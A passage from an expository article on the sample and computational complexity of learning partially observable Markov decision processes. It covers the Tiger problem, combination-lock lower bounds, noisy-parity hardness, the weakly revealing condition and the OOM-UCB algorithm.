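# Which partially observed decision problems can be learned efficiently, and what they must assume

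## Decision problems with a hidden state, and what a learning guarantee promises

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step without fully seeing the state of its situation. The agent's actions change the state at random, and the agent receives signals whose probabilities depend on the state. Examples include a robot with noisy sensors and a poker player who cannot see the other hands. The model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the state directly.

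The mathematics goes back to control theory, where Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, studied a controller with imperfect knowledge of the state. Operations researchers developed it further, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought their methods to artificial intelligence. All of that work assumed that the agent knows the probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know them and has to learn by trial how its actions change the state and what the signals indicate about it. In the worst case, the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, so researchers look for assumptions that exclude the worst cases but keep the interesting ones.

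### The model

Most of the learning theory uses a finite version with a fixed number of steps. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022), by Liu, Chung and colleagues, sets it out with these pieces:

- $S$ hidden states, $A$ actions and $O$ possible observations;
- a horizon $H$, the number of steps in one episode;
- an initial distribution $\mu_1$ over the hidden states;
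- transition probabilities $\mathbb{T}_h(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ at step $h$ moves the state from $s$ to $s'$;
- emission probabilities $\mathbb{O}_h(o \mid s)$, the chance of observation $o$ in state $s$, which together form an $O \times S$ table, the emission matrix, with one column for each state;
- a known reward $r_h(o)$ between 0 and 1 for each observation.

At step $h$ the agent receives an observation $o_h$ and the reward $r_h(o_h)$, then picks an action $a_h$, and the state changes. The episode ends after $H$ actions, and the next one starts from a newly drawn first state. The agent never learns what the states were. Liu and colleagues make the reward depend on the observation because a reward that depended directly on the state would give the agent a second signal about it that the emission matrix doesn't describe.

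The history at step $h$ is everything the agent has seen and done, $(o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{h-1}, o_h)$. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every possible history. Its value $V^\pi$ is the expected total reward of an episode, and $V^\star$ is the highest value of any policy. In an MDP, a good policy can ignore the past because the current state contains everything that matters for the future. In a POMDP, the best action after a given observation can depend on earlier observations and actions. With two observations and three actions, there are about 3.7 quadrillion possible sequences of observations and actions over twenty steps.

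### Beliefs, and the Tiger problem

An agent that knows the model can compress its history into a belief: the probability $b(s)$ of each hidden state, given all past actions and observations. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that nothing is lost in the compression. Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same future, so an optimal policy needs only the belief. The rule that keeps it up to date is the Bayes filter. After action $a$ and observation $o$ (and with the step index left out), the belief $b$ becomes

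$$b'(s') = \frac{\mathbb{O}(o \mid s') \sum_{s} \mathbb{T}(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{x} \mathbb{O}(o \mid x) \sum_{s} \mathbb{T}(x \mid s, a)\, b(s)}.$$

The sum in the numerator applies the transition to the old belief. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely it makes the observation, and the denominator rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The standard small example is the Tiger problem, which *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman) adapted from an older puzzle. The agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and reports the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the two doors at random, and the signal at that step is a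 coin flip. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, still uses these probabilities and payoffs in its released code and caps an episode at twenty steps.

Suppose the agent starts at 50:50, listens, and hears a growl on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the transition changes nothing, and the filter gives

$$b'(\text{left}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85.$$

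A second growl on the left raises the belief to $0.85^2 / (0.85^2 + 0.15^2) \approx 0.97$. A growl on the right would have returned it to 0.5. Each growl multiplies the odds for its side by the same factor, $0.85/0.15 \approx 5.7$, so the belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of left and right growls.

The payoffs determine how much listening is enough. At a belief of 0.85, opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, which is worse than paying 1 to listen again. At 0.97, the expected payoff is about $+6.7$. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the optimal policy for the long-running version of the problem. Consistent with these payoffs, the agent listens until one side leads by two growls, then opens the other door. When they lowered the accuracy of listening to 65%, the required lead rose to five.

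All of this arithmetic uses the figure 0.85, so an agent that does not know how reliable its hearing is cannot run the filter. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs*, give this as the reason learning does not reduce to planning over beliefs. In a fully observed problem the learner can at least count how often an action led from one state to another, but here it cannot, because it does not observe the states.

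### The four-state version of Tiger

In Tiger, the probability of a signal depends on the last action as well as the current state, so the problem does not quite fit the definition above, where it depends on the state alone. A growl is informative after listening but not after opening a door. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, count Tiger among the standard problems in which some actions do not distinguish the states.

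The repair is to move the missing information into the state. Kaelbling and colleagues mention a conversion of this kind for signals that depend on the previous state, at the price of a larger state space. For Tiger it takes four states, each of which records where the tiger is and what kind of signal the agent has just received. The emission matrix becomes:

| | Tiger left, real growl | Tiger right, real growl | Tiger left, coin flip | Tiger right, coin flip |
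|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear left | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hear right | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Listening leads to the real-growl state on the tiger's current side. Opening either door leads to one of the two coin-flip states, each with probability one half. An episode also starts in one of these two states, since no listening has happened yet. Planning is unaffected, because the last action determines which half of the table applies and the belief about the tiger is the same as before.

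The four-state version describes only the signals. Tiger's payoffs depend on where the tiger was, and a complete learning problem would have to include them in the agent's observations. Without seeing the payoffs, a learner could never tell whether a growl on the left means the tiger is on the left or on the right, because both cases produce exactly the same signals.

### How far apart two beliefs look

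The four-state version is overcomplete, meaning it has fewer observations than hidden states. Tiger restricted to listening has two states and two observations, so it is undercomplete, the term for problems with at least as many observations as states. The emission matrix turns a belief over $S$ states into a distribution over $O$ observations, so if $O$ is smaller than $S$, it must map some different beliefs to the same distribution. In the four-state Tiger, an even split between the two real-growl states and an even split between the two coin-flip states both give "hear left" with probability one half, so no number of samples of a single observation can distinguish them.

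Having enough observations does not guarantee that they say much. To measure how much they say, the theory compares the distance between two beliefs with the distance between the observation distributions they produce. The $\ell_1$ distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences of their entries. It runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the total variation distance familiar from statistics. Take the matrix for listening:

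$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The belief that the tiger is certainly on the left and the belief that it is certainly on the right are at distance 2. Listening produces signals with distribution $(0.85, 0.15)$ under the first belief and $(0.15, 0.85)$ under the second, and these distributions are at distance $0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4$. So listening keeps 70% of the distance between the two beliefs, and because there are only two states, it keeps the same percentage for any other pair of beliefs.

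The smallest singular value measures the same thing in Euclidean ($\ell_2$) distance. For a matrix with at least as many rows as columns, it is the smallest factor by which the matrix scales the length of any nonzero vector. $M$ leaves the vector $(1, 1)$ unchanged and turns $(1, -1)$ into $(0.7, -0.7)$, so its singular values are 1 and 0.7. The second direction matters because moving along it shifts probability from one state to the other. If listening is right with probability $p \ge 1/2$, the smallest singular value is $2p - 1$, which is 0.3 at an accuracy of 65% and 0 for a coin flip. For an overcomplete problem, the $S$-th singular value of the emission matrix counts as 0. The weakly revealing condition, the most studied of the assumptions that make learning possible, is a lower bound on the $S$-th singular value.

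The gap between the two measures can widen as the number of states grows. If one belief is uniform over $n$ states and another is uniform over $n$ different states, their $\ell_1$ distance is 2 for every $n$, while their Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{2/n}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, note that converting a guarantee in the Euclidean measure into one in the $\ell_1$ measure loses a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. A polynomial bound remains polynomial after this loss, but a bound becomes far worse if the affected quantity is in an exponent.

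### PAC guarantees and regret

A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value is at least $V^\star - \varepsilon$. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC guarantee gives a number of episodes $N(\varepsilon, \delta)$, called the sample complexity, that is enough for the algorithm to find such a policy, except with a probability of at most $\delta$. The definition allows a failure probability $\delta$ because any learner can draw unrepresentative data, and $N$ usually depends on $\delta$ only logarithmically. The guarantee holds for every problem in the class, since the learner does not know which one it faces.

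*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the best possible rate for fully observed problems as $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to constants and logarithms. The usual requirement for POMDPs is looser, namely that $N$ be polynomial in $S$, $A$, $O$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$. This still rules out a learner that tries every sequence of actions, which needs on the order of $A^H$ episodes, and one that treats every history as a separate state, which needs on the order of $(OA)^H$. With three actions and twenty steps, $A^H$ is about 3.5 billion, while the fully observed rate for four states and $\varepsilon = 1$ is 96,000. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the fully observed rate by eight and raises $A^H$ to about $10^{19}$.

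Strictly read, the demand also excludes quasipolynomial bounds, which grow like $K^{\log K}$ in the size $K$ of the problem. It allows large exponents, and some published bounds are far too large to be practical. The bound for a restricted class is normally polynomial in the inverse of a parameter that measures the strength of the assumption, such as the smallest singular value. If that parameter is exponentially small in $H$, the bound is exponential in $H$.

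Regret counts what the agent loses while it is still learning. If it plays policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, then after $K$ episodes its regret is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V^\star - V^{\pi_k} \right).$$

A regret bound of the form $C\sqrt{K}$ implies a PAC guarantee with little extra work. The average loss per episode is at most $C/\sqrt{K}$, so after $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes a policy picked at random from those played so far is $\varepsilon$-optimal on average. Converting a PAC guarantee into a regret bound gives a weaker rate. An agent with only a PAC algorithm can explore for a while, losing up to $H$ in each episode, and then stick with the policy it found. The best division of time between the two phases gives regret of order $K^{2/3}$, which is the rate Liu and colleagues obtain in the overcomplete case. The choice between the two measures depends on whether mistakes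 during training matter, as they do with patients but usually not in a simulator.

### Episodes, planning time and learning time

Sample complexity counts only episodes, so an algorithm with a polynomial bound on it may still need an impractical amount of computing time to choose its next action. It therefore helps to distinguish three quantities: the number of episodes, the computing time to plan when the model is known, and the total computing time to learn when it is unknown.

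Planning in a POMDP is hard even without the problem of learning. For an MDP in which the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most $K$, dynamic programming finds the best policy in about $K^4$ operations. Exact planning for POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody expects a polynomial-time algorithm. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) describes the two obvious methods. Working through all histories takes time of order $(OA)^H$. Laying a grid over the space of beliefs avoids the histories, but the grid needs a number of points exponential in $S$. Finding an approximately optimal policy is also hard in the worst case.

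The total time to learn is at least the number of episodes, since the computer has to read the data. It also cannot be much smaller than the time to plan approximately, because anyone who knows the model can run the learning algorithm on simulated episodes. A fast learning algorithm therefore implies that few episodes are enough and that approximate planning is fast. The converse does not hold, and the number of episodes and the planning time are independent of each other. In a combination lock with a secret sequence of actions and no informative signal before the last step, planning with a known model only requires reading the sequence off the transition table, but a learner has to try exponentially many sequences. If the class contains a single known model, learning takes no data, but planning can be as hard as it is in general.

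Realistic classes fall in between. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues learns weakly revealing problems from polynomially many episodes, but before each episode it has to find the most favourable model among all those consistent with the data. They give the running time of a naive implementation as $e^{\Omega(HS^2A + HSO)}$. Even with four states, four observations, three actions and twenty steps, the expression $HS^2A + HSO$ equals 1,280. Papers commonly avoid this difficulty by assuming an oracle, a subroutine that solves the hard optimisation and whose running time isn't counted. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), which studies the related problem with several players, states that its statistical guarantees hold whether or not the computation is feasible.

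Results that bound the total time are rarer. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, gave the first that makes an assumption only about the observations, with quasipolynomial data and time. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) adds certain problems with deterministic dynamics and certain latent MDPs, where the only hidden part is a context that stays fixed for the whole episode. Tang and colleagues' algorithm draws a model at random from its current posterior, the probability it assigns to each candidate model given the data, and passes that model to an ordinary POMDP solver. It runs on small problems with the approximate solvers now available, but the proof assumes a solver that returns an optimal policy.

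## Why no algorithm can learn every such problem efficiently

A problem with only two hidden states is enough to show that no algorithm learns every POMDP from a polynomial number of episodes. It is known as the combination lock, and Liu and colleagues describe it as follows:

- At every step the hidden state is either "on track" or "failed", and each episode starts on track.
- At each step from 1 to $H-1$, one of the $A$ actions is correct. It keeps an on-track agent on track, and any other action leads to the failed state, which has no exit.
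- Before the last step, the observation is the same blank in both states.
- At step $H$ the observation shows the state. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it is still on track, and there is no other reward.

The correct actions form a secret sequence of length $H-1$. The best policy plays that sequence and has value 1.

### Counting the episodes

Blank observations give the agent nothing to react to, so in each episode it can only try a sequence of actions and see the result. A failure rules out that one sequence but doesn't show which action was wrong.

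Suppose the secret is drawn uniformly from all $N = A^{H-1}$ sequences. The chance of finding it within $K$ episodes is at most $K/N$. If the search fails, the learner can still guess a policy. A policy within 1/2 of the best must play the secret sequence with probability at least 1/2, and no policy can play more than two sequences that often, so the guess adds at most $2/N$. The chance of success is therefore at most $(K+2)/N$. This bound is an average over secrets, so every algorithm has at least one secret for which its chance of success is no higher.

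A lock with two actions and 21 steps has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible action sequences, and the agent needs about 524,000 episodes for an even chance of success. At a thousand episodes per second, trying every sequence takes about 17 minutes. With twenty more steps, it takes about 35 years. If the agent could see the state, it would work out the sequence one action at a time and fail at most 20 times in the 21-step lock.

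This form of argument comes from Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*. They proved a lower bound of order $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for problems with two states per step, deterministic transitions and very few observations. The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ arises because rewards are noisy, so the learner must try a sequence many times to tell whether it is slightly better than the others. They also showed that the learner still needs exponentially many episodes if it knows that it only has to compete with policies that ignore the past, or if it instead has a list of candidate value functions that includes the right one.

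### Signals that carry little or no information

The bound of order $A^{H-1}$ episodes still holds when the screen is not blank. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020) built a lock with two on-track states and two failed states. At every step, a fair coin flip determines which of the two on-track states the agent enters, or which of the two failed states if it has gone off track. Before the last step, the agent observes only the result of the coin flip. These observations vary and are exact functions of the state, but the agent learns nothing from them about whether it is on track.

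That version has four states and two observations, but a lock with more observations than states can be exactly as hard. Jin and colleagues showed this by splitting one of the two observations into four, which the environment picks from at random. The new lock has five observations, and its emission matrix before the last step has rank 2, so the fourth singular value is 0.

The natural repair is to require a singular value above zero. Liu and colleagues tested how much that achieves with a lock that occasionally reveals its state. At each step before the last, the agent sees the true state with probability $\alpha$ and a dummy symbol otherwise:

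$$\begin{pmatrix} \alpha & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha \\ 1-\alpha & 1-\alpha \end{pmatrix}.$$

The smallest singular value of this matrix is exactly $\alpha$. In $K$ episodes the agent expects to see the state fewer than $K\alpha H$ times before the last step. If $K$ is at most $1/(2\alpha H)$, there is a good chance that it never does, and then it faces the original lock. Liu and colleagues conclude that any algorithm needs a number of episodes of order at least

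$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha H},\; A^{H-1}\right\}.$$

In the lock with 21 steps and two actions, the agent can work out the correct actions in order if $\alpha$ is 0.1. It plays the actions it already knows, tries one action at the next step, and repeats this until it sees the resulting state. This takes about ten episodes per action, or about 200 in all. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, 23,000 episodes will more likely than not pass without an informative signal before the last step.

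So requiring only that the singular value be positive can't guarantee efficient learning, because this holds for every $\alpha > 0$, however small. The condition has to specify a minimum singular value, and the bound on episodes has to grow as that minimum shrinks. The same applies to any other measure of information that can be made arbitrarily close to zero within this family of locks.

### Hard to plan, with nothing to learn

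Planning in the lock only requires reading the correct actions off the transition table, so all of the difficulty is in gathering data, and unlimited computing power wouldn't reduce the number of episodes needed. The lower bound also doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

Other POMDPs are hard even when the agent knows the full model. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that exact planning is PSPACE-complete for horizons of polynomial length (a condition noted in *Revealing POMDPs*, 2025). According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, exact planning is still PSPACE-hard when the transition probabilities are the same at every step and each state always produces the same observation.

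The reason is that a POMDP can encode a logic puzzle. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* illustrates a reduction of this kind with the formula

$$(x_1 \vee \neg x_2) \wedge (\neg x_1 \vee x_3).$$

The formula has two clauses, and an assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies it if each clause contains at least one true term. We can turn the formula into a POMDP by having the environment secretly draw one of the clauses, a construction Golowich and colleagues use for a related bound. The agent then sets $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in turn. The hidden state records which clause was drawn and whether the agent's choices have satisfied it yet, and the agent earns 1 at the end if they have. Because the agent never learns which clause was drawn, it can be sure of the reward only if its assignment satisfies both. Setting all three variables to true works here. For a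 large formula, deciding whether the highest expected reward is 1 means solving the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

PSPACE-hardness follows if the environment sets every second variable by a coin flip that the agent can see. The best value is then 1 exactly when the agent has a winning reply to every series of flips. Deciding whether such replies exist is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, which *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes as a game between two players. In this simple encoding, a strategy that fails on one series of flips in a million still has a value very close to 1, so an approximate planner could miss the failure. The same paper fixes this with a stronger encoding, in which the best value is large if the first player can always win and much smaller otherwise.

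Unlike the bound for the lock, the hardness of planning is conditional: if P equalled PSPACE, exact planning would take polynomial time.

### Enough data, but no fast algorithm

A third kind of difficulty arises when a modest amount of data determines the answer but nobody knows how to compute it quickly. The standard example is learning parity with noise. Let $T$ be a secret subset of the positions $1, \dots, n$. Each example consists of $n$ random bits and a label. The parity of the bits in $T$ is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The label is this parity, flipped with some probability $\eta$ below 1/2. The task is to learn to predict the parity.

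With $n = 100$ and 10% noise, a thousand examples are plenty to identify the true subset. It agrees with about 90% of the labels, while any other subset agrees with about 50%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the deviation of averages, the chance that at least one wrong subset agrees with 70% or more is below one in 40,000. But there are about $10^{30}$ subsets to check.

Each example is a linear equation, so without noise, adding equations together would quickly isolate the unknowns one by one. With noise, this fails because the errors accumulate. The sum of $t$ equations has correlation $(1-2\eta)^t$ with the truth, which is about 0.000014 for 10% noise and 50 equations. The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003) looks for much smaller groups of equations that isolate an unknown. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) explains that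 the algorithm needs $2^{\Theta(n/\log n)}$ examples, and about that much time, to find them.

Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, a paper first presented in 2005, point out that noisy parity fits inside a hidden Markov model with four states. A hidden Markov model is a POMDP in which the agent has no choices and only watches. The encoding works like this:

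1. The hidden state is a pair consisting of the current bit and a running parity, which starts at 0.
2. At step $i$ the environment draws a new random bit and shows it.
3. If $i$ belongs to $T$, the bit is added to the running parity, so that a 1 flips it. Otherwise the running parity stays the same. The observer never sees it.
4. After $n$ bits, one last observation shows the running parity, flipped with probability $\eta$.

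For $n = 4$ and $T = \{1, 3\}$, one sequence could go as follows:

| Step | Visible bit | In the secret subset? | Hidden running parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | no | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | no | 0 |

The last observation is then 0, or 1 if the noise flips it. The secret subset appears only in the transition probabilities, which set the steps where the bit affects the parity.

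A fast algorithm for learning hidden Markov models would also solve noisy parity. Each noisy parity example could be given to the algorithm as a sequence of $n+1$ observations. The learned model would then give the probability of the last observation after any $n$ bits, and the more likely value would be the parity.

Mossel and Roch trace the difficulty to the transition matrices. The next state depends on the previous one only through the running parity, so every matrix in the construction has rank 2 and determinant 0. They give an algorithm that learns the model in polynomial time when the determinants are not too close to 0 and no state is too rare.

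This result does not by itself show that reinforcement learning is hard because, as Jin and colleagues observe, an agent may be able to act well without estimating the model. The result extends to reinforcement learning if the agent must also guess the last observation before seeing it, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess. With 10% noise, the best expected reward is 0.9, and a policy within 0.04 of that has to predict the parity correctly at least 95% of the time. An algorithm that learns this decision problem quickly would again solve noisy parity.

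The argument in this section depends on the assumption that noisy parity has no polynomial-time algorithm, which had been neither proved nor refuted as of autumn 2026. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls it a foundational assumption in cryptography. The best running times the paper lists are $2^{O(\eta n)}$, or $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ with a correspondingly large number of examples. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) derive new hardness results from the assumption.

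The assumption here is about random equations, and nobody has shown that this version of the problem is NP-hard. Aggarwal and colleagues note that NP-hardness is known for worst-case versions with enough noise, where the equations can be arbitrary.

### The lock as a test

The lock gives a quick check on any proposed condition for efficient learning. If the lock satisfies the condition, a guarantee of learning it in fewer than order $A^{H-1}$ episodes is false. If the lock violates the condition, it helps to know which clause excludes it, because the guarantee depends on that clause.

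| Proposed condition | Does the 21-step lock satisfy it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few states, actions and observations | Yes | Two states, two actions, three observations |
| Deterministic transitions | Yes | The action and the state fix the next state |
| At least as many observations as states | Yes | Three observations, two states |
| A best policy that needs no memory | Yes | The correct action depends only on the step |
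| The value of an action depends only on the current observation | No | After a blank, the correct action is worth 1 on track and 0 after a failure |
| The $S$-th singular value of the emission matrix is at least $\alpha > 0$ at every step | No | It is 0 at every step before the last |

The first four conditions can't be enough, even together. Krishnamurthy and colleagues adopted the fifth, and the sixth is the weakly revealing condition.

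Passing the test does not bound computing time. Block MDPs, in which each observation can come from only one hidden state, exclude the lock, but cryptographic lower bounds on learning time still apply to them.

Some conditions allow the lock, but with a larger bound on the number of episodes. The $m$-step revealing condition of Liu and colleagues requires that the next $m$ observations together distinguish the states. The lock satisfies this condition once $m = H$, because those observations then include the last one. Their bound on the number of episodes is polynomial in $A^m$, which for this lock is exponential in $H$. They also use the lock to prove that needing on the order of $A^{m-1}$ episodes is unavoidable.

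## Observations that carry some information about every hidden state

In the combination lock, the "on track" and "failed" states look the same until the last step. The weakly revealing condition excludes the lock by requiring the observations at every step to distinguish the hidden states at least slightly. Jin and colleagues used the condition as a technical assumption in 2020, and Liu and colleagues later named it and gave a simpler algorithm for problems that satisfy it.

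### The condition

A POMDP is $\alpha$-weakly revealing, for a number $\alpha > 0$, if the $S$-th largest singular value of its emission matrix is at least $\alpha$ at every step:

$$\sigma_S(\mathbb{O}_h) \ge \alpha \quad \text{for } h = 1, \dots, H.$$

When there are at least as many observations as states, this is the same as requiring $\|\mathbb{O}_h x\|_2 \ge \alpha \|x\|_2$ for every vector $x$ with one entry per state. If $x$ is the difference between two beliefs, the resulting observation distributions are at least $\alpha$ times as far apart as the beliefs, in Euclidean distance. The constant $\alpha$ cannot exceed 1, because each column of $\mathbb{O}_h$ is a probability distribution and so has Euclidean length at most 1.

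Listening in Tiger has $\alpha = 0.7$. If listening is right with probability $0.5 + \delta$, then $\alpha = 2\delta$, so an accuracy of 51% gives $\alpha = 0.02$. The lock has $\alpha = 0$ because its two columns are equal before the last step. The singular value is also 0 in every overcomplete problem, so the condition can hold only if $O \ge S$.

It isn't enough for every pair of states to look different. Take three states and three observations with the emission matrix

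$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All the columns differ, but the third is the average of the other two, so $\alpha = 0$. We could build a lock from these states in which a coin flip at every step puts an on-track agent in state 1 or state 2, while a failed agent stays in state 3. The observations before the last step would then have the same distribution whether or not the agent had failed. Liu and colleagues prove that the emission matrix has rank $S$ exactly when any two mixtures of states with no state in common give different observation distributions, which rules out this lock. The bound $\alpha$ also sets a minimum size for this difference.

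Listening on its own satisfies the condition, but the full Tiger problem fails it because the two coin-flip states in the four-state version have identical columns in the observation matrix. Including the payoffs in the observations wouldn't help, since a payoff shows where the tiger was before it moved. Tiger requires the multi-step version of the condition, which considers several future observations together.

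The value of $\alpha$ also depends on how many different observations a state can produce. Suppose each of two states shows a random picture from its own set of 5,000, and the sets don't overlap. A single picture identifies the state, but each column has length $1/\sqrt{5000}$, so $\alpha \approx 0.014$. That is lower than the 0.02 for listening that is right 51% of the time. For block MDPs in general, Liu and colleagues give the bound $\alpha \ge 1/\sqrt{O}$.

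The weakly revealing condition doesn't restrict how the hidden state changes. Jin and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees required full-rank transition matrices and assumed that the agent would reach every state often enough without exploring deliberately. Without those assumptions, some states may be reachable only through a particular series of actions, so the agent has to explore to find them.

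### Predictions without hidden states

If the emission matrix has rank $S$, we can rewrite the model entirely in terms of observations and actions.

For a fixed sequence of actions, the probability of the observations is

$$\mathbb{P}(o_1, \dots, o_H \mid a_1, \dots, a_{H-1}) = \mathbb{O}_H(o_H \mid \cdot)\, D_{H-1} \cdots D_1\, \mu_1, \qquad D_h = \mathbb{T}_{h,a_h}\, \mathrm{diag}(\mathbb{O}_h(o_h \mid \cdot)).$$

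The formula is the Bayes filter without the rescaling. It runs from right to left, starting with the initial distribution $\mu_1$. The diagonal matrix multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that this state emits $o_1$, and the transition matrix then moves the probabilities to the next states.

A matrix of rank $S$ with $S$ columns has a left inverse $\mathbb{O}_h^\dagger$, for which $\mathbb{O}_h^\dagger \mathbb{O}_h$ is the identity. We can therefore insert $\mathbb{O}_h^\dagger \mathbb{O}_h$ in front of $\mu_1$ and between neighbouring factors without changing the result. Regrouping gives

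$$\mathbf{B}_h = \mathbb{O}_{h+1}\, D_h\, \mathbb{O}_h^\dagger$$

as the matrix for step $h$. Let $\mathbf{b}_0 = \mathbb{O}_1 \mu_1$ be the distribution of the first observation. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(o_1, \dots, o_H \mid a_1, \dots, a_{H-1}) = \left[ \mathbf{B}_{H-1} \cdots \mathbf{B}_2\, \mathbf{B}_1\, \mathbf{b}_0 \right]_{o_H}.$$

The subscript $o_H$ denotes the entry for the last observation. Each $\mathbf{B}_h$ is an $O \times O$ matrix that depends on the observation and the action at step $h$. Jin and colleagues call these matrices observable operators and trace the idea to 1960s automata theory and to Herbert Jaeger's observable operator models.

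An operator takes a list of probabilities for the current observation and returns the list for the next. The left inverse recovers the belief from the first list, the diagonal matrix inside $D_h$ updates it for the observation, and the transition matrix updates it for the action.

In Tiger with listening only, the tiger stays where it is, so the transition matrix is the identity. The operator for hearing a growl on the left is

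$$\mathbf{B}(\text{left}) = M \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix} M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8725 & -0.1275 \\ 0.1275 & 0.1275 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Before the first growl, the prediction is $\mathbf{b}_0 = (0.5, 0.5)$. Multiplying it by the operator gives $(0.3725, 0.1275)$, the probabilities of hearing left then left, and left then right. They add up to 0.5, the probability that the first growl is on the left, and dividing by that sum gives a 74.5% chance that the next growl is also on the left. The operator has a negative entry, so it isn't a table of probabilities, but products of operators still give correct probabilities.

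### Where the factor $1/\alpha$ comes from

The left inverse magnifies errors in the estimated frequencies. Suppose the true probability of hearing left is 0.5, but the agent estimates it as 0.52. At 85% accuracy, inverting the emission matrix gives a belief of $(0.52 - 0.15)/0.7 \approx 0.529$ that the tiger is on the left, which is close to the correct 0.5. At 51% accuracy, the same error gives $(0.52 - 0.49)/0.02 = 1.5$, which isn't a valid probability. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the agent would need $(0.7/0.02)^2 = 1{,}225$ times as many samples at 51% accuracy to estimate the belief equally well. In general, the left inverse can increase the $\ell_1$ size of an error by a factor of up to $\sqrt{S}/\alpha$.

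The factor $\sqrt{S}/\alpha$ multiplies an error only once, however many steps follow, even though a product of many operators contains many left inverses. Inside the product, each left inverse stands next to the emission matrix that it inverts, and the two cancel. Only the left inverse at the step where the error arises remains. The matrices after it only move and divide up probability, so they can't increase the total error over all possible observations. Without this cancellation, errors could grow exponentially with the number of steps. For 85% accuracy, inversion multiplies an error by up to $1/0.7$, and twenty such factors would come to about 1,250. The bound on the number of episodes would then be exponential in $H$.

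### OOM-UCB

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, OOM-UCB (observable operator model with upper confidence bound), estimates the operators from the frequencies of short runs of observations. In Tiger, let $P$ contain the probabilities of two successive growls and $Q$ the probabilities of three successive growls of which the middle one is on the left. The rows stand for the latest growl and the columns for the earliest:

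$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3725 & 0.1275 \\ 0.1275 & 0.3725 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.30875 & 0.06375 \\ 0.06375 & 0.06375 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These matrices satisfy $\mathbf{B}(\text{left})\, P = Q$. The agent can estimate $P$ and $Q$ by counting growls and then compute the operator as $QP^{-1}$, without finding out where the tiger is.

The same identity holds in general for the observations at steps $h-1$, $h$ and $h+1$ when the agent fixes its actions at steps $h-1$ and $h$. In larger problems $P$ often has no inverse, for example because the agent has not yet reached some of the states. Many operators then fit the counts equally well, and the agent has to decide which to act on.

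OOM-UCB explores using the standard principle of optimism. Among the models that satisfy the weakly revealing condition and whose operators fit the counts up to sampling error, it finds the model and policy with the highest value. Then, for every step $h$ and every pair of actions, the agent follows the chosen policy up to step $h-2$, takes the two actions, and records the three observations. One iteration takes about $HA^2$ episodes. At the end, the algorithm outputs one of its policies at random.

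Jin and colleagues prove that this policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal with probability at least 2/3 after a number of iterations of order

$$\frac{H^4 S^6 A^4 O^3}{\alpha^8 \varepsilon^2},$$

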